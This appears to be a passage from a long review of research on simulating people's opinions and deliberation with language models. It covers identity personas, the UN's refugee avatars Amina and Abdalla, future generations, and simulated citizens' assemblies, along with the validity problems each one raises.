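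*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) used the same Singaporean survey to test a newer model, GPT-5.4, with 14 facts about each person. The model still got some national averages badly wrong. One question asked whether immigration to Singapore gives asylum to persecuted political refugees, on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 2 (agree). Real people averaged 0.52 and synthetic respondents 1.76. The model seems to have answered for immigration in general instead of for Singapore. Putting all the questions in one prompt reduced the synthetic average only to 1.30.

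There is much less evidence on minority languages. The prompts printed in both Singaporean studies are in English. Tan and colleagues tested three models built for South-East Asia. Before fine-tuning, one of them had the highest accuracy of the seven smaller models (53.0%) and another had the lowest (35.6%). After fine-tuning, the model that had been least accurate became the most accurate, at 72.0%. So training on regional text may give a model useful knowledge that a persona prompt alone doesn't bring out. But it can't supply knowledge that nobody has written down. Wang and colleagues note that 37% of the world's people had never used the internet, and that some cultures pass on knowledge mainly by speech.

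### More than one identity

Vendors offer simulations of narrow groups, such as older Muslim women, because real surveys include so few people from them. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) tested such simulations in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*. They compared opinions simulated by eight models with real opinions from 15 rounds of Pew's surveys, for every combination of identities with at least 20 real respondents.

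Among real people, the effects of separate identities roughly add up. For example, if 50% of patients support storing conversations, and support is 10 points higher among older patients and 15 points lower among Muslims, then support among older Muslims should be about 50 + 10 − 15 = 45%. The simulations mostly didn't combine identities this way. In 75% to 82% of the groups, one of a persona's two identities explained its answers better than the sum of both, and adding a third identity changed almost nothing. In the example above, a model that used only age would put support among older Muslims at 60%, and one that used only religion would put it at 35%.

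The models most consistently ignored race and religion, the identities that had the strongest effects on real people's opinions. Cheng and colleagues found caricatures of Black and Middle Eastern people, but in free writing generated for personas with one label each, whereas the results here are survey answers generated for personas with several labels. A model could well exaggerate race when it is the only information in the prompt and neglect it when age and sex are also included, so an operator can't assume that the error always goes in the same direction.

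None of the prompting strategies that Rennard and Xypolopoulos tried fixed the problem. Fine-tuning looks more promising, because Tan and colleagues' models improved on combinations they hadn't been trained on, such as age with religion. But the models had been trained on age and religion separately, so a model could have improved by learning more about one identity while still ignoring the other.

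### Do the remedies work?

Replacing a label with a name is one of the few remedies researchers have tested directly. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) explains that descriptors such as "a Hispanic woman" may be more closely tied to stereotypes in the training text than names are. Names also often appear next to what their owners wrote. When Wang and colleagues replaced "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, the answers usually moved closer to those of real Black participants but still differed from them. The improvement was less reliable for white people. No name identifies someone as blind or undocumented, so this remedy isn't available for many of the groups the health service is most likely to misrepresent.

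Other changes to the prompt or settings did less. Wang and colleagues reminded the model that being a Black woman was "only one part of your identity", but this made little visible difference in a small test with one question. When they raised GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.4, its answers became partly nonsensical and were still less varied than people's on three of four measures.

An operator who only wants a wide range of reactions to a draft may not need identity labels. When Wang and colleagues used random personal details instead, such as owning a cat named George, three of the four models gave their widest range of answers. One of the study's measures somewhat overstates this range because the answers often repeated the details.

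Richer profiles should help in principle, especially if they contain the person's own words, which come from a member of the group. Interviews did make digital twins more accurate, but more facts don't always help. Morris and colleagues point out that a statistical model learns from data how much each fact matters, whereas a prompted language model hasn't been trained to do this. *Necessary for What?* (2026) adds that a person's earlier answers may be less informative on a question nobody has asked before, so the demographic labels may have more influence. The health service's questions about chatbot records are new in this way.

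Newer models may be better, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with a large American election survey and found weaknesses in their subgroup results, which sellers often present as a strength of simulation. Wang and colleagues predict that models will keep portraying groups as outsiders see them as long as they learn mainly by predicting online text. They base this prediction on how models are trained, and their own experiment covers only models from 2023. To repeat it on today's models, other researchers would have to recruit new participants, because the consent terms prevent the team from releasing the human answers.

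Real surveys miss minorities too, as defenders of simulation can fairly point out. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* cites Crockett and Messeri's response that simulated people can reinforce the gaps in existing samples while seeming to fill them. A survey with only 20 blind patients has a margin of error of about 22 points, so readers can see that they shouldn't rely on it. Simulating 2,000 blind patients would appear to reduce the margin to about 2 points, even if every simulated patient reflected the same mistaken idea of blindness.

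The small survey may also be more accurate. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, a random sample of 20 people would be off by about 9 points on average. Pew's twins were off by about 15 points when predicting Black adults' answers. This comparison is rough because the questions differ and the service couldn't easily choose blind patients at random. But telephoning 20 patients costs little, and they can say if they find the question misguided.

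## Can a model speak for people who were never asked?

Simulation seems most useful for people who are hard or impossible to consult, because there is so little other evidence of their views. For the same reason, it is very hard to tell whether the simulation is right. The health service can telephone 20 blind patients, but it would struggle to find 20 undocumented migrants willing to talk, and it can't consult people who will be born in 2050.

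### Why accuracy might not carry over

Every accuracy figure depends on answers from real people. An operator who uses such a figure to justify simulating anyone else is relying on an argument like this:

1. Researchers asked some people a set of questions.
2. They simulated the same people, and the simulated answers were close to the real ones.
3. The model will therefore be about as close for people whom nobody has asked.

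The third step is an assumption. Testing it would require asking the remaining people, and their answers would make the simulation unnecessary. Statistical methods can correct a simulation's errors, but they also need answers from the people concerned.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) classes this kind of argument as heuristic, because researchers treat simulated estimates as human ones without any statistical adjustment. It also cites the more optimistic Kozlowski and Evans, who suggest that a good match in one setting may be enough to justify simulating people whose answers are difficult or impossible to get. They have a point, since all prediction goes from cases we have seen to cases we haven't. But the risk depends a lot on why the answers are missing.

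For ordinary patients, the risk is small. If the service picks 500 of them at random and finds that the simulation is off by 3 points on storing conversations, it is probably off by about as much for the rest, because the two groups differ only by chance. But that check covers only one question and one model. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) concludes that researchers need to check simulations against human answers for each hypothesis and model.

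The risk is much greater for undocumented migrants, because fear of the authorities can make someone both avoid surveys and oppose storage. Statisticians call the missing answers "missing not at random", meaning that whether we get an answer depends on what it would have been. Suppose trusted clinics manage to interview a fifth of these migrants, and 50% of those interviewed accept storage. The simulation also predicts 50%, so it passes the check. If only 10% of the others would accept storage, the true figure is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%, and the simulation's estimate is 32 percentage points too high.

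Checking the national total wouldn't reveal this. If undocumented migrants are 2% of patients and 60% of everyone else accepts storage, the total must be between 58.8% and 60.8%, whatever the migrants think. So a vendor could truthfully advertise a total accurate to within two points without knowing anything about the migrants' views.

The service could get some indirect evidence by checking whether the simulation is less accurate for patients who answered only after a third reminder than for those who answered at once. If so, it is probably even less accurate for people who never answer. If not, that is only mildly reassuring, because a patient who replies late is very different from one who is hiding from the state.

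### Amina and Abdalla

In 2025, the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research tried simulating hard-to-reach people with two talking video avatars, "Ask Amina" and "Ask Abdalla". Amina plays a Sudanese refugee in the Metche camp in Chad. Abdalla plays a commander in the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group whose violence in Darfur many of the refugees fled. Eduardo Albrecht led the project, and Liselott Hitz, formerly of Doctors Without Borders, led research on the avatars. According to People of Color in Tech's *The UN Has Created AI-Generated Refugees* (2025), Abdalla began in a class that Albrecht taught on AI for conflict prevention.

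UNU-CPR's *AI Agents in Humanitarian Action* lists three intended uses: surveys in dangerous places, practice for negotiators, and simulated dialogue within communities. Albrecht (2025), in *Does the United Nations need agents?*, adds that Amina's quick answers could help make a case to donors about which groups need aid most.

The avatars run on OpenAI's language models through HeyGen, a service for making video avatars. Each avatar has its own collection of documents, which includes dozens of surveys and reports as well as folklore, religious texts, local news and social media posts. When someone asks a question, software searches the collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Albrecht describes an AI "anthropologist agent" that gathers the documents by itself. Ali Madad, a designer who attended the launch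 workshop, disputes this in *Ask Amina* (2025), writing that the material was not gathered autonomously and that the avatars had no goals, planning or memory.

To test Amina, the team asked 20 questions based on four surveys that were not in the document collection. An answer was correct if it matched the most common answer among real refugees. Amina got 16 right, or 80%. These were the four wrong answers:

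| Question | Real refugees | Amina |
|---|---|---|
| Do you have anaemia? | Over 80% had it | Had no diagnosis |
| Are you vaccinated for measles? | 96.4% were | Wasn't sure |
| Have you received an education? | 77% of women had not | Yes |
| Did your children attend school in Sudan in 2023? | 54% of households said no | Yes |

The anaemia answer may be more realistic than the score suggests, since people often don't know they are anaemic without a blood test. The two answers about schooling are more worrying, because they make Amina's family better educated than most.

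The 80% is also less impressive than it sounds. Twelve of the 20 were yes-or-no questions, and the most common answer to ten of them was yes, so a program that always answered yes would have got ten right, compared with Amina's eight. Amina got the other eight right, but one of them by naming three of the four dangers listed. Seven of the 20 questions covered just three facts: most of the refugees are women and children, they depend on food aid, and most of the children are out of school. Amina put the share of women and children at "nearly 90 per cent", the figure in the survey report. The model could have learned that figure in training, even though the report wasn't in the document collection.

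Albrecht acknowledges that the sample was small and that the avatars may answer differently each time. A bigger limitation is that the test used questions refugees had already answered, nearly all about living conditions. A good score would therefore be weak evidence that the avatars can predict what refugees think of a new proposal, such as replacing food rations with cash.

Abdalla, a simulated commander, was not tested numerically. In a published practice negotiation, he first insists on military escorts for aid convoys, but moments later he welcomes a monitoring scheme "without military involvement" and then asks for "a balanced solution". Albrecht considers this mixture of resistance and conditional cooperation typical of armed groups, but he did not compare it with real negotiations. Abdalla also sounds a lot like a polite chatbot, so a negotiator who practised on him might be badly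 unprepared for a real commander.

The team also had the two avatars talk to each other. The Amina avatar called it "encouraging" that someone in Abdalla's position was calling for aid and education, though it later challenged him about the harm his actions had done. Albrecht reports "surprising points of agreement", but chatbots tend to be agreeable, so their conversation is very weak evidence that real refugees and RSF fighters would agree on anything.

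### The criticism and the answer

At the workshop, Grainne O'Hara, a former director of international protection at the UN refugee agency, asked why anyone would build a synthetic refugee when real ones can speak for themselves. Daniel Naujoks of Columbia University objected that a single voice standing in for millions misrepresents them. Madad also reports that someone asked anonymously about avatars built from the UN's own reports, "are we just talking to ourselves?" 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* points out that the UN itself considers dehumanisation a major problem for refugees.

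An avatar such as Amina, built from aid agencies' reports, can make those reports easier to search, but it has no information about anything the agencies failed to ask about. If no report mentions that women avoid a certain water point because of the guards there, Amina's answers can't include that fact. An aid worker who hears fluent, first-person answers may be less likely to notice the gap than one who reads the reports.

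Albrecht (2025), in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action*, replies that the avatars are not a ready solution and should complement contact with refugees rather than replace it. Hitz said the team built the avatars quickly, with few resources, to raise such questions before anyone could bypass them. Her colleague Eleonore Fournier-Tombs warned that someone else would otherwise build and deploy something similar without asking. Albrecht also recommends that refugee-led organisations from Darfur have real authority to approve or change an avatar like Amina. That would give at least some refugees control over how it portrays them, although one workshop participant asked what would happen if the community disagreed.

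The working paper is less clear that avatars should only complement older methods. It says they could replace those methods in high-risk situations, where simulated answers may be better than no data at all. Real surveys in such places have serious problems too, such as untrained interpreters and respondents who say whatever they think will bring aid. But staff would rarely be without data, because the avatar draws on documents they could read themselves. The avatar helps only if its answers are more accurate than the staff's own judgement after reading those documents, which Albrecht did not test. Surveys are also hardest to run in active war zones and epidemics, where conditions change fast and old reports are least reliable.

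UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, said in a July 2026 statement about AI in general that any models it deploys will include human verification and that humans must continue to make decisions affecting people's lives.

### People who don't exist yet

A refugee in Metche has an opinion about food rations that could be measured, even if nobody has asked for it. The preferences of people not yet born may be partly undetermined, because what they will want can depend on what we decide now.

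Suppose the health service stores all conversations by default. By 2060, most adults have grown up with this, and 80% are happy with it. If the service deletes conversations instead, 80% of adults in 2060 are happy with deletion and find the idea of storage alarming. Even a perfect prediction of both outcomes would not settle which rule the service should choose, because each rule would have the support of the people who grew up under it. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that major policies also affect who will exist, because they change when people meet and have children. A model would therefore have no single future public to simulate.

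We can more easily predict that, under either rule, people in 2060 probably won't want an insurer to refuse them cover because of something their mother once told a chatbot. This is a claim about their interests, and we can argue for it without predicting any survey answers. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016 who speaks up for such interests, and people don't treat the commissioner's advice as a survey of future generations.

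Published attempts to simulate future generations with language models seem to be rare. *Artificial Utopia* (2025), which proposes computer simulations of more democratic societies, gives one reason they would be difficult. Models learn from text produced by present-day cultures, and it is still unclear whether they can represent even the change in values that a citizens' assembly might cause. A simulated respondent from 2060 may therefore mostly express the values of the 2020s.

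Researchers could partly test whether a model can forecast changes in opinion by training it only on text from before 1980 and asking it to predict the results of surveys from 2020. Success would be good evidence that it can, at least over that period, but it wouldn't show which of two possible future publics should count.

### Animals and ecosystems

Designers have also tried to represent non-humans. *Would the Trees Dim the Lights?* (2023) explores a method for including them in a local council's plans for smart street lighting. The method uses the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires.

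*Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning* (2026) reports the views of researchers in human-computer interaction on using AI to represent species and ecosystems. The researchers could bring non-human perspectives into a discussion without giving them a voice or a body, but adding either made the representation highly sensitive to design choices. Planners could form very different impressions of the same pollution data depending on whether a river's voice was calm or angry.

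Bats have interests, and an ecologist can measure how street lights affect their feeding. But they have no opinions about the lights that a simulation could get right or wrong. A simulated bat that talks might make planners pay more attention to the ecologist's measurements, though any preference it expressed beyond them would be the designer's invention.

### Tests that need few human answers

If real answers are scarce, tests that can reject bad simulations without them would still help. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) presented two such tests in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They tried the tests on nine models, which rated claims from a set of 160 on a six-point scale for potential harm to specific groups. Each model answered as men, as women, and as an average person.

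The first test is for logical consistency. If men rate a claim 2 on average and women rate it 4, the average for everyone can't be 5. For some weight q between 0 and 1, it should be true that:

average rating = q × men's rating + (1 − q) × women's rating

The weak version of the test allows q to vary between claims and requires the average to fall between those of the two groups on a set share of claims, such as 80%. The strong version requires the same q for every claim in a topic, as would be expected if the answers came from one stable population.

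The results cover 96 combinations of six of the models, four divisive topics and four ways of wording the prompt. Only 12 passed the weak test at the 80% level and 2 at the 90% level, while 19 passed the strong test. The weak test can be harsh when a model gives men and women almost the same rating. If men are at 3.0 and women at 3.1, an average of 3.2 fails, though the error is tiny. An operator could also calculate the average from the two groups instead of asking the model for it. Still, so many failures are a good reason to doubt that the answers describe any coherent population.

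The second test compares the simulation with what people who know the subject expect. Men and women should agree about whether obvious claims such as "A circle is round" are harmful, and should differ on claims about abortion. No model met both expectations. Seven of the nine models had a significant gender gap on the obvious claims, and the other two, GPT-4 and Mistral, had no significant gap on abortion.

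Neumann and colleagues also collected about 1,600 human ratings as a small benchmark. The older GPT-3.5 models often exaggerated gender differences on less divisive topics, while the newer models mostly understated them on divisive ones. For abortion claims, GPT-5-mini's gap between women and men was 1.89 points smaller than the human gap, a very large difference on a six-point scale. After fine-tuning on human ratings of 40 claims, GPT-3.5 met every expectation, but its score on the weak consistency test fell from 44% to 19%. A simulation can therefore agree well with human data on one test and still be incoherent on another.

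Failing these tests tells us much more than passing them. Neumann and colleagues acknowledge that a pass shows only basic viability. Suppose the health service's simulation shows that 50% of undocumented migrants accept storage, along with 60% of other patients and 59.8% of all patients. Undocumented migrants are 2% of patients, so these numbers are consistent. They also match the staff's expectation that migrants worry more about privacy. The simulation would pass both tests even if only 18% of undocumented migrants actually accept storage.

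The second test is also weakest for the people we know least about. Staff may get their expectations about migrants from the same news stories and charity reports that a model learned from. If the staff and the model share a stereotype, the simulation will pass the test because of it.

### The empty chair

Using a model to suggest perspectives missing from a discussion between real people mostly avoids the validation problem. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) tested such a tool at a three-day student assembly on how a university should reduce its carbon emissions. The 19 delegates had volunteered, so most were keen on sustainability, and none were staff or local residents.

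In a one-hour session, groups of four or five delegates drafted questions for a panel of experts while the tool transcribed their conversation. GPT-4o then invented three people whom the assembly's decisions might affect. The delegates picked one and read what that person disagreed with and thought was missing. They could also have the tool write a question from that person's point of view, then decide whether to use it.

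One invented person was Tony, who owned a small business. A delegate concluded that Tony cared about climate change but couldn't afford to act on it. Two groups then proposed questions about how the university's policies would affect small businesses, and both questions were close to ones the tool had suggested. Delegates didn't choose most of the tool's questions, often because they were too general or repeated ones the delegates already had. They rated the tool highest for sparking discussion of missing perspectives.

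This is the strongest case I know of for simulating absent people, because the tool can be useful without being accurate. Whether small businesses can afford a policy is a good question even if no real owner would have put it that way. The delegates judged the question on its merits and could get the answer from an expert, so they didn't need to know what percentage of business owners agreed with Tony.

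The evidence that the tool works is limited. There was no control group, so ordinary role-play might have worked as well, although students at an earlier assembly had found it hard to play assigned characters convincingly. Delegates reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but they had also spent the day in other discussions. The tool's instructions also helped it identify missing stakeholders by suggesting university employees and local people and requiring at least one person with little interest in sustainability.

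Fulay and Roy did not ask business owners or university staff whether the invented people represented them well. One delegate worried that the tool could stifle diverse voices by becoming a poor substitute for inviting them, and suggested that it list missing points instead of inventing people. That seems right to me for the health service. A list could include the question "Can the immigration authorities get these records?", which the service's lawyers could answer the same day. If the tool instead simulated a migrant who asked the question and said he was satisfied with the answer, the service would have no way to check that opinion.

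## Can simulated citizens deliberate in place of real ones?

Real students deliberated at the student assembly on carbon emissions, with simulated people supplying some of the questions. An organisation could also simulate the whole discussion. The health service, for example, might put synthetic patients into groups of six, have them argue about storing chatbot conversations, and report their conclusions as those of patients.

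### What discussion adds to a poll

Unlike an ordinary poll, a deliberative poll is meant to measure what people would think if they knew more about the question. Organisers survey a random sample, give the participants balanced briefing material, let them question experts and discuss the subject in small groups, and then repeat the survey.

Suppose 55% of patients support storage at first. During a weekend of discussion, one patient mentions that her ex-husband knows her password. Several others, who had thought only about hackers, change their minds. By Sunday, support is down to 45%. The service could not have learned the new figure, or the reason for it, from the first poll.

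Deliberation also tends to bring opinions somewhat closer together. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares earlier deliberative polls on American politics and AI policy with 4,088 conversations in which people discussed the same questions with a language model. Average answers shifted in broadly similar ways. But the standard deviation of answers, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell by 0.13 in the deliberative polls and rose by about 0.1 after the model conversations. Perhaps information and arguments are enough to shift the average answer, but people need contact with each other for their opinions to converge.

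Taking part can also change people in ways that a survey doesn't measure. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* lists seven "deliberative muscles", which include listening attentively, tolerating conflict and examining one's own beliefs. A simulated assembly gives patients no practice in any of these. Even if it correctly predicted that deliberation would lower support from 55% to 45%, the actual patients would know no more than before, and a new poll would still find 55%.

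### Debates that drift towards the model's view

*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) reports an influential early test. GPT-3.5 played 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, each with an invented life story, in debates about gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Some debates included a third agent told only "You are an American", whose answers indicated the model's own leanings.

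The partisan agents drifted towards the third agent's position, even when that agent was absent. Pairs of Republican agents became more moderate as they talked, whereas like-minded people often make each other more extreme. The researchers then trained a different model, Mistral, to favour a different position. Agents with the same life stories now moved towards that position, which is good evidence that the model's leaning caused the drift.

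A simulated debate may therefore end with roughly the view the model would have given at the start. If the health service's model favours storage, its synthetic patients could end up favouring storage regardless of whom they are meant to represent.

### Do the participants start with the right opinions?

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used much the same debate format with six models, most of them far newer than GPT-3.5. It sets two conditions for a simulated deliberation meant to represent a public. The participants must start with the opinions that the population actually holds, and they must influence one another through what they say.

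The test of the first condition used 640 Korean personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region, each with a short life story. The personas answered eight questions from two national surveys, one about the environment and the other about South Korea's low birth rate. Each question offered a choice between two policies.

The main model, GPT-6-sol, was off by 29 percentage points on average when predicting demographic groups' answers. Almost all its personas preferred promoting flexible work for parents to raising the cap on parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of real people. Only 11% of the personas preferred tax benefits to cash payments for families, compared with 56% of real people. In 110 comparisons where one group in the survey supported a policy more than another, the personas got the direction right in 49, got it wrong in 51, and tied in ten.

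Jang and colleagues also gave the personas the original questionnaire, since part of the gap might have come from the real respondents having longer lists of options, but the results were no better. The other five models were off by 23 to 31 points per question. The life stories didn't improve on basic demographics. The main model was off by 41 points with no persona, 30 with four demographic facts, and 31 with the full story.

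The personas were also far too alike. On three questions with eight or nine options, the researchers compared people of the same sex, age, education level and region. Two real people who matched on all four traits gave the same first and second choices only 4% to 8% of the time, while two matching personas did so 46% to 47% of the time. This flattening is especially harmful in deliberation, because if six synthetic patients start with nearly the same opinions and reasons, they have little to learn from one another, however long they talk.

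### The sealed monologue

Jang and colleagues had personas debate in groups of six, with three on each side of a question. Each persona spoke once per round for three rounds and could see everything said so far. Before the debate and after each round, each persona chose a side, and this choice never entered the conversation.

The simulated debates looked a lot like deliberation. Depending on the model, 41% to 50% of the agents had switched sides by the end. In the main model's transcripts, as scored by two other language models, the share of turns responding to a specific earlier point rose from 70% in the first round to 94% in the third. The average agent gave 2.3 distinct reasons in its first turn and 4.1 over the whole debate, and about three quarters of agents gave reasons for both sides.

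The researchers then reran the same groups. Each agent again spoke three times, but could see only its own earlier statements. If other agents' arguments had caused most of the changes of mind, most of those changes should have disappeared.

In the monologues, 39% to 44% of agents switched sides, and the groups ended in nearly the same place as after debates. On housing support, for example, an average of 5.70 of the main model's six agents favoured looser income limits for loans after a debate, compared with 5.55 after a monologue. In five of the six models, the average difference between debate and monologue was less than half an agent per group.

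Random variation in the answers can't explain all this movement. When Jang and colleagues repeated the survey without letting the agents speak, 16% of the main model's answers changed, but the groups stayed close to an even split. Producing arguments seems to move the agents, even with nobody to argue against. They may be persuading themselves or drifting towards the model's default answer, and the experiment doesn't show which. The groups did tend to end on the side that most personas had chosen in the survey.

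Other agents still had some effect. Debate outcomes differed from monologue outcomes by about 0.3 agents per group more than two runs of the same monologue differed from each other. For the main model, this excess was largest, at 1.2 agents, on the only question that really divided its personas, whether to protect the environment through penalties or voluntary action. So agents may influence each other more when the model has no strong default.

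Adding one line to the prompt that told each agent which side it supported had a much larger effect, even when the agent had just chosen that side. Switching fell from 48% to 0% in the main model and to between 1% and 15% in the others. The health service could therefore report that discussion changed about half of its patients' minds, or that their views were firm, depending on whether the prompt included that line.

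Reading the transcripts wouldn't reveal the problem, because groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well as the others on giving reasons, showing respect and responding to earlier points. The monologues, where there was nobody to respond to, also scored at least as well as the debates on reasons and respect.

### Replaying a real deliberative poll

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among panel members who had chosen a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they studied the arguments, and 59.2% after a three-day session.

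These figures understate the effect of the process because they leave out undecided people, who fell from 35.8% of the panel at the start to 3.3% at the end. Across the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. So most of the undecided people made up their minds, and they divided in roughly the same proportions as those who had already chosen.

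For each model, Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from real first-wave survey records, using each respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the question, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and then debated in 83 groups of six. The table shows support for resuming among those who chose a side.

| | Start | After reading | After debate | After monologue |
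|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the real panel's conclusion. Qwen came within about two points of the panel after the reading stage, but only because its support had fallen by 28 points while the panel's had risen by two. Someone who saw only that stage might have thought the simulation was very accurate.

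When the researchers asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. To check whether recall of the real case had distorted the debates, the researchers repeated the experiment with a fictional plant name, but no model came more than two points closer to the real result.

A further experiment tested how agents treat one another's arguments. Each agent received a statement against its current position, with the same wording whether the statement was unlabelled or attributed to a particular source. In the main model, 93% of agents changed sides when the statement was labelled as their own previous turn, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. Agents that accept almost anything presented as their own words, but little from other participants, are a poor model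 of people learning from each other, even though citizens in a real assembly should sometimes doubt what others say.

The agents did usually identify which of two groups was more supportive. The models were right in 17 to 21 of the 21 comparisons where the real groups differed by more than five points at the start. The agents' profiles included party, which the 640 personas' profiles did not, and party was probably a strong clue to views on nuclear power.

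The replay also involved much less information and discussion than the real event. Panel members heard from experts, asked them questions and held moderated discussions. Each agent had two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, three short turns to speak and a profile containing only five facts. The organisers have not released individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody can check whether the right agents changed their minds. A longer simulation with richer profiles might well do better, but a longer debate can't correct the starting figures, which ranged from 29% to 89% before the agents had read or said anything.

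### Changing opinions with articles about pasta

The Korean results could be specific to one country or one set of models. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, ran a related test with American data. They used *America in One Room*, a 2019 event at which 526 registered voters received balanced briefings and discussed five areas of policy. Participants answered questions before and after the event about people in the opposing party, such as whether those people were thinking clearly. Their hostility fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

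Five language models, given matching profiles and the same kind of briefing, reacted very differently. GPT-5.1's personas became 0.50 points more hostile. The personas of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B became 1.04 to 1.42 points less hostile, five to seven times the human change. DeepSeek V3's personas hardly changed.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the main test gave the models only briefings, while the real participants also met one another. Meeting political opponents may well do more to reduce hostility than reading about policy.

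In a control experiment, Wali and Tayyab replaced the political briefings with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility among both GPT-5.1 and Gemini personas then fell by 0.75 points, more than three times as much as it had fallen among real people after the whole event. Wali and Tayyab take the difference between the two kinds of briefing as evidence that political content triggers stereotypes in the models. The result also suggests that before-and-after comparisons can be badly misleading, because some of the change may come from adding any text at all to the prompt. A health service that briefed synthetic patients on data protection would therefore need a control group briefed on an unrelated topic.

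### Measuring whether a group reasons together

A simulated assembly might be useful even if it didn't reproduce a real one, as long as its members reasoned well together. Flechtner (2026) tests this in *The Deliberative Deficit* with the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies.

Participants first rate a list of considerations, which in the health service's case might include "Doctors give better advice when they know my history" and "The police could demand my records". They then rank a few policies, such as storing conversations, deleting them, or asking each patient. For every pair of participants, researchers calculate one Spearman correlation between their ratings of the considerations and another between their policy rankings. The two correlations will be equal if the pair agree about the considerations as much as they agree about the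 policies.

Deliberative Reason Index = 1 − 2 × average over pairs of |correlation on considerations − correlation on preferences|

In a group of two patients whose correlation is 0.6 on considerations and 0.2 on preferences, the index is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. They share many concerns but rank the policies quite differently, which suggests that at least one of them hasn't connected their concerns to their ranking. If their correlation on preferences rises to 0.5 after they talk, and the one on considerations stays the same, the index rises to 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8.

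The patients don't have to agree to score well. If both correlations are −0.5, the index is at its maximum of 1, because the patients differ as much in the policies they want as in the things they care about. Deliberation theorists call this shared understanding of a disagreement "meta-consensus".

But five copies of the same patient would also score 1, since all their correlations would be 1. The index therefore needs a separate measure of diversity, for which Flechtner uses the average distance between participants' full sets of answers.

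### What 1,980 runs found

Flechtner ran groups of five agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, including climate policy, Swiss healthcare and a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Most of the 11 set-ups used a single model, such as GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5, but two mixed models from different companies. In a third of the 1,980 runs, the agents only answered a survey twice, as a control. In the other 1,320, they also talked for two rounds, with either a simple instruction to deliberate or detailed advice to give reasons, consider other perspectives and avoid premature consensus.

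The simulated discussions scored almost as well as human ones. Software that rates qualities such as respect and justification gave them an average of 2.939 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.980 for speakers at Europolis, a deliberative poll of Europeans. The comparison is rough, since Europolis was a separate event from the 12 assemblies. Scores for the simulated discussions also varied far less, with a standard deviation of about 0.13, compared with 0.43 for the human ones.

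The gains in shared reasoning were much smaller. With detailed advice, discussion raised the index by about 0.03 relative to the control, compared with about 0.10 in the real assemblies. With the simple instruction, the effect was even smaller and could easily have been zero. The index rose most, by about 0.24, on the Fremantle bridge, and fell on Swiss healthcare and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. Flechtner concludes that simulated deliberation works better on practical questions than on ones where people's values conflict. This is plausible, and would be a problem for a service deciding who may read medical conversations, but results on individual topics are only weak evidence for it.

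Even the overall comparison is uncertain, because twelve topics are too few to show reliably that real discussion produces three times the simulated gain. The 95% interval for the simulated gain with detailed advice runs from −0.004 to 0.076, which overlaps with the interval for real assemblies, 0.026 to 0.196.

The simulated groups were clearly less diverse than the real ones. Real participants started with an average distance of 18.8 between their answers, which fell to 17.6 after deliberation. Simulated groups started at about 6.5 and moved slightly further apart. Combining models from different companies raised the starting figure only to about 9.5. According to Flechtner, the agents rarely defended incompatible positions and mostly added detail to a view they already shared.

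Flechtner also draws on a 2025 study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri, who gave 54 models the surveys from 24 real deliberations. The models averaged 0.18 on the index and people averaged 0.34, with people scoring higher in 19 of the 24 cases, but more than half of the models performed about as well as people on average across the cases. The people had already deliberated and the models hadn't, so the study measures the gap between unprepared models and an informed public but provides little evidence about what simulated discussion could add.

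### Does adding disagreement help?

An obvious objection to the diversity result is that Flechtner's agents had no personas in the main study, so each group in a single-model set-up was essentially five copies of one model with the same instructions. Any vendor would at least give the agents different profiles.

Flechtner ran a pilot of 60 simulated deliberations, using two models and three topics. Software sorted the real participants in each assembly into five clusters by how they had rated the considerations. A language model then described each cluster's point of view, and each agent in a group received a different description. The descriptions were therefore based on real people's opinions rather than demographic labels.

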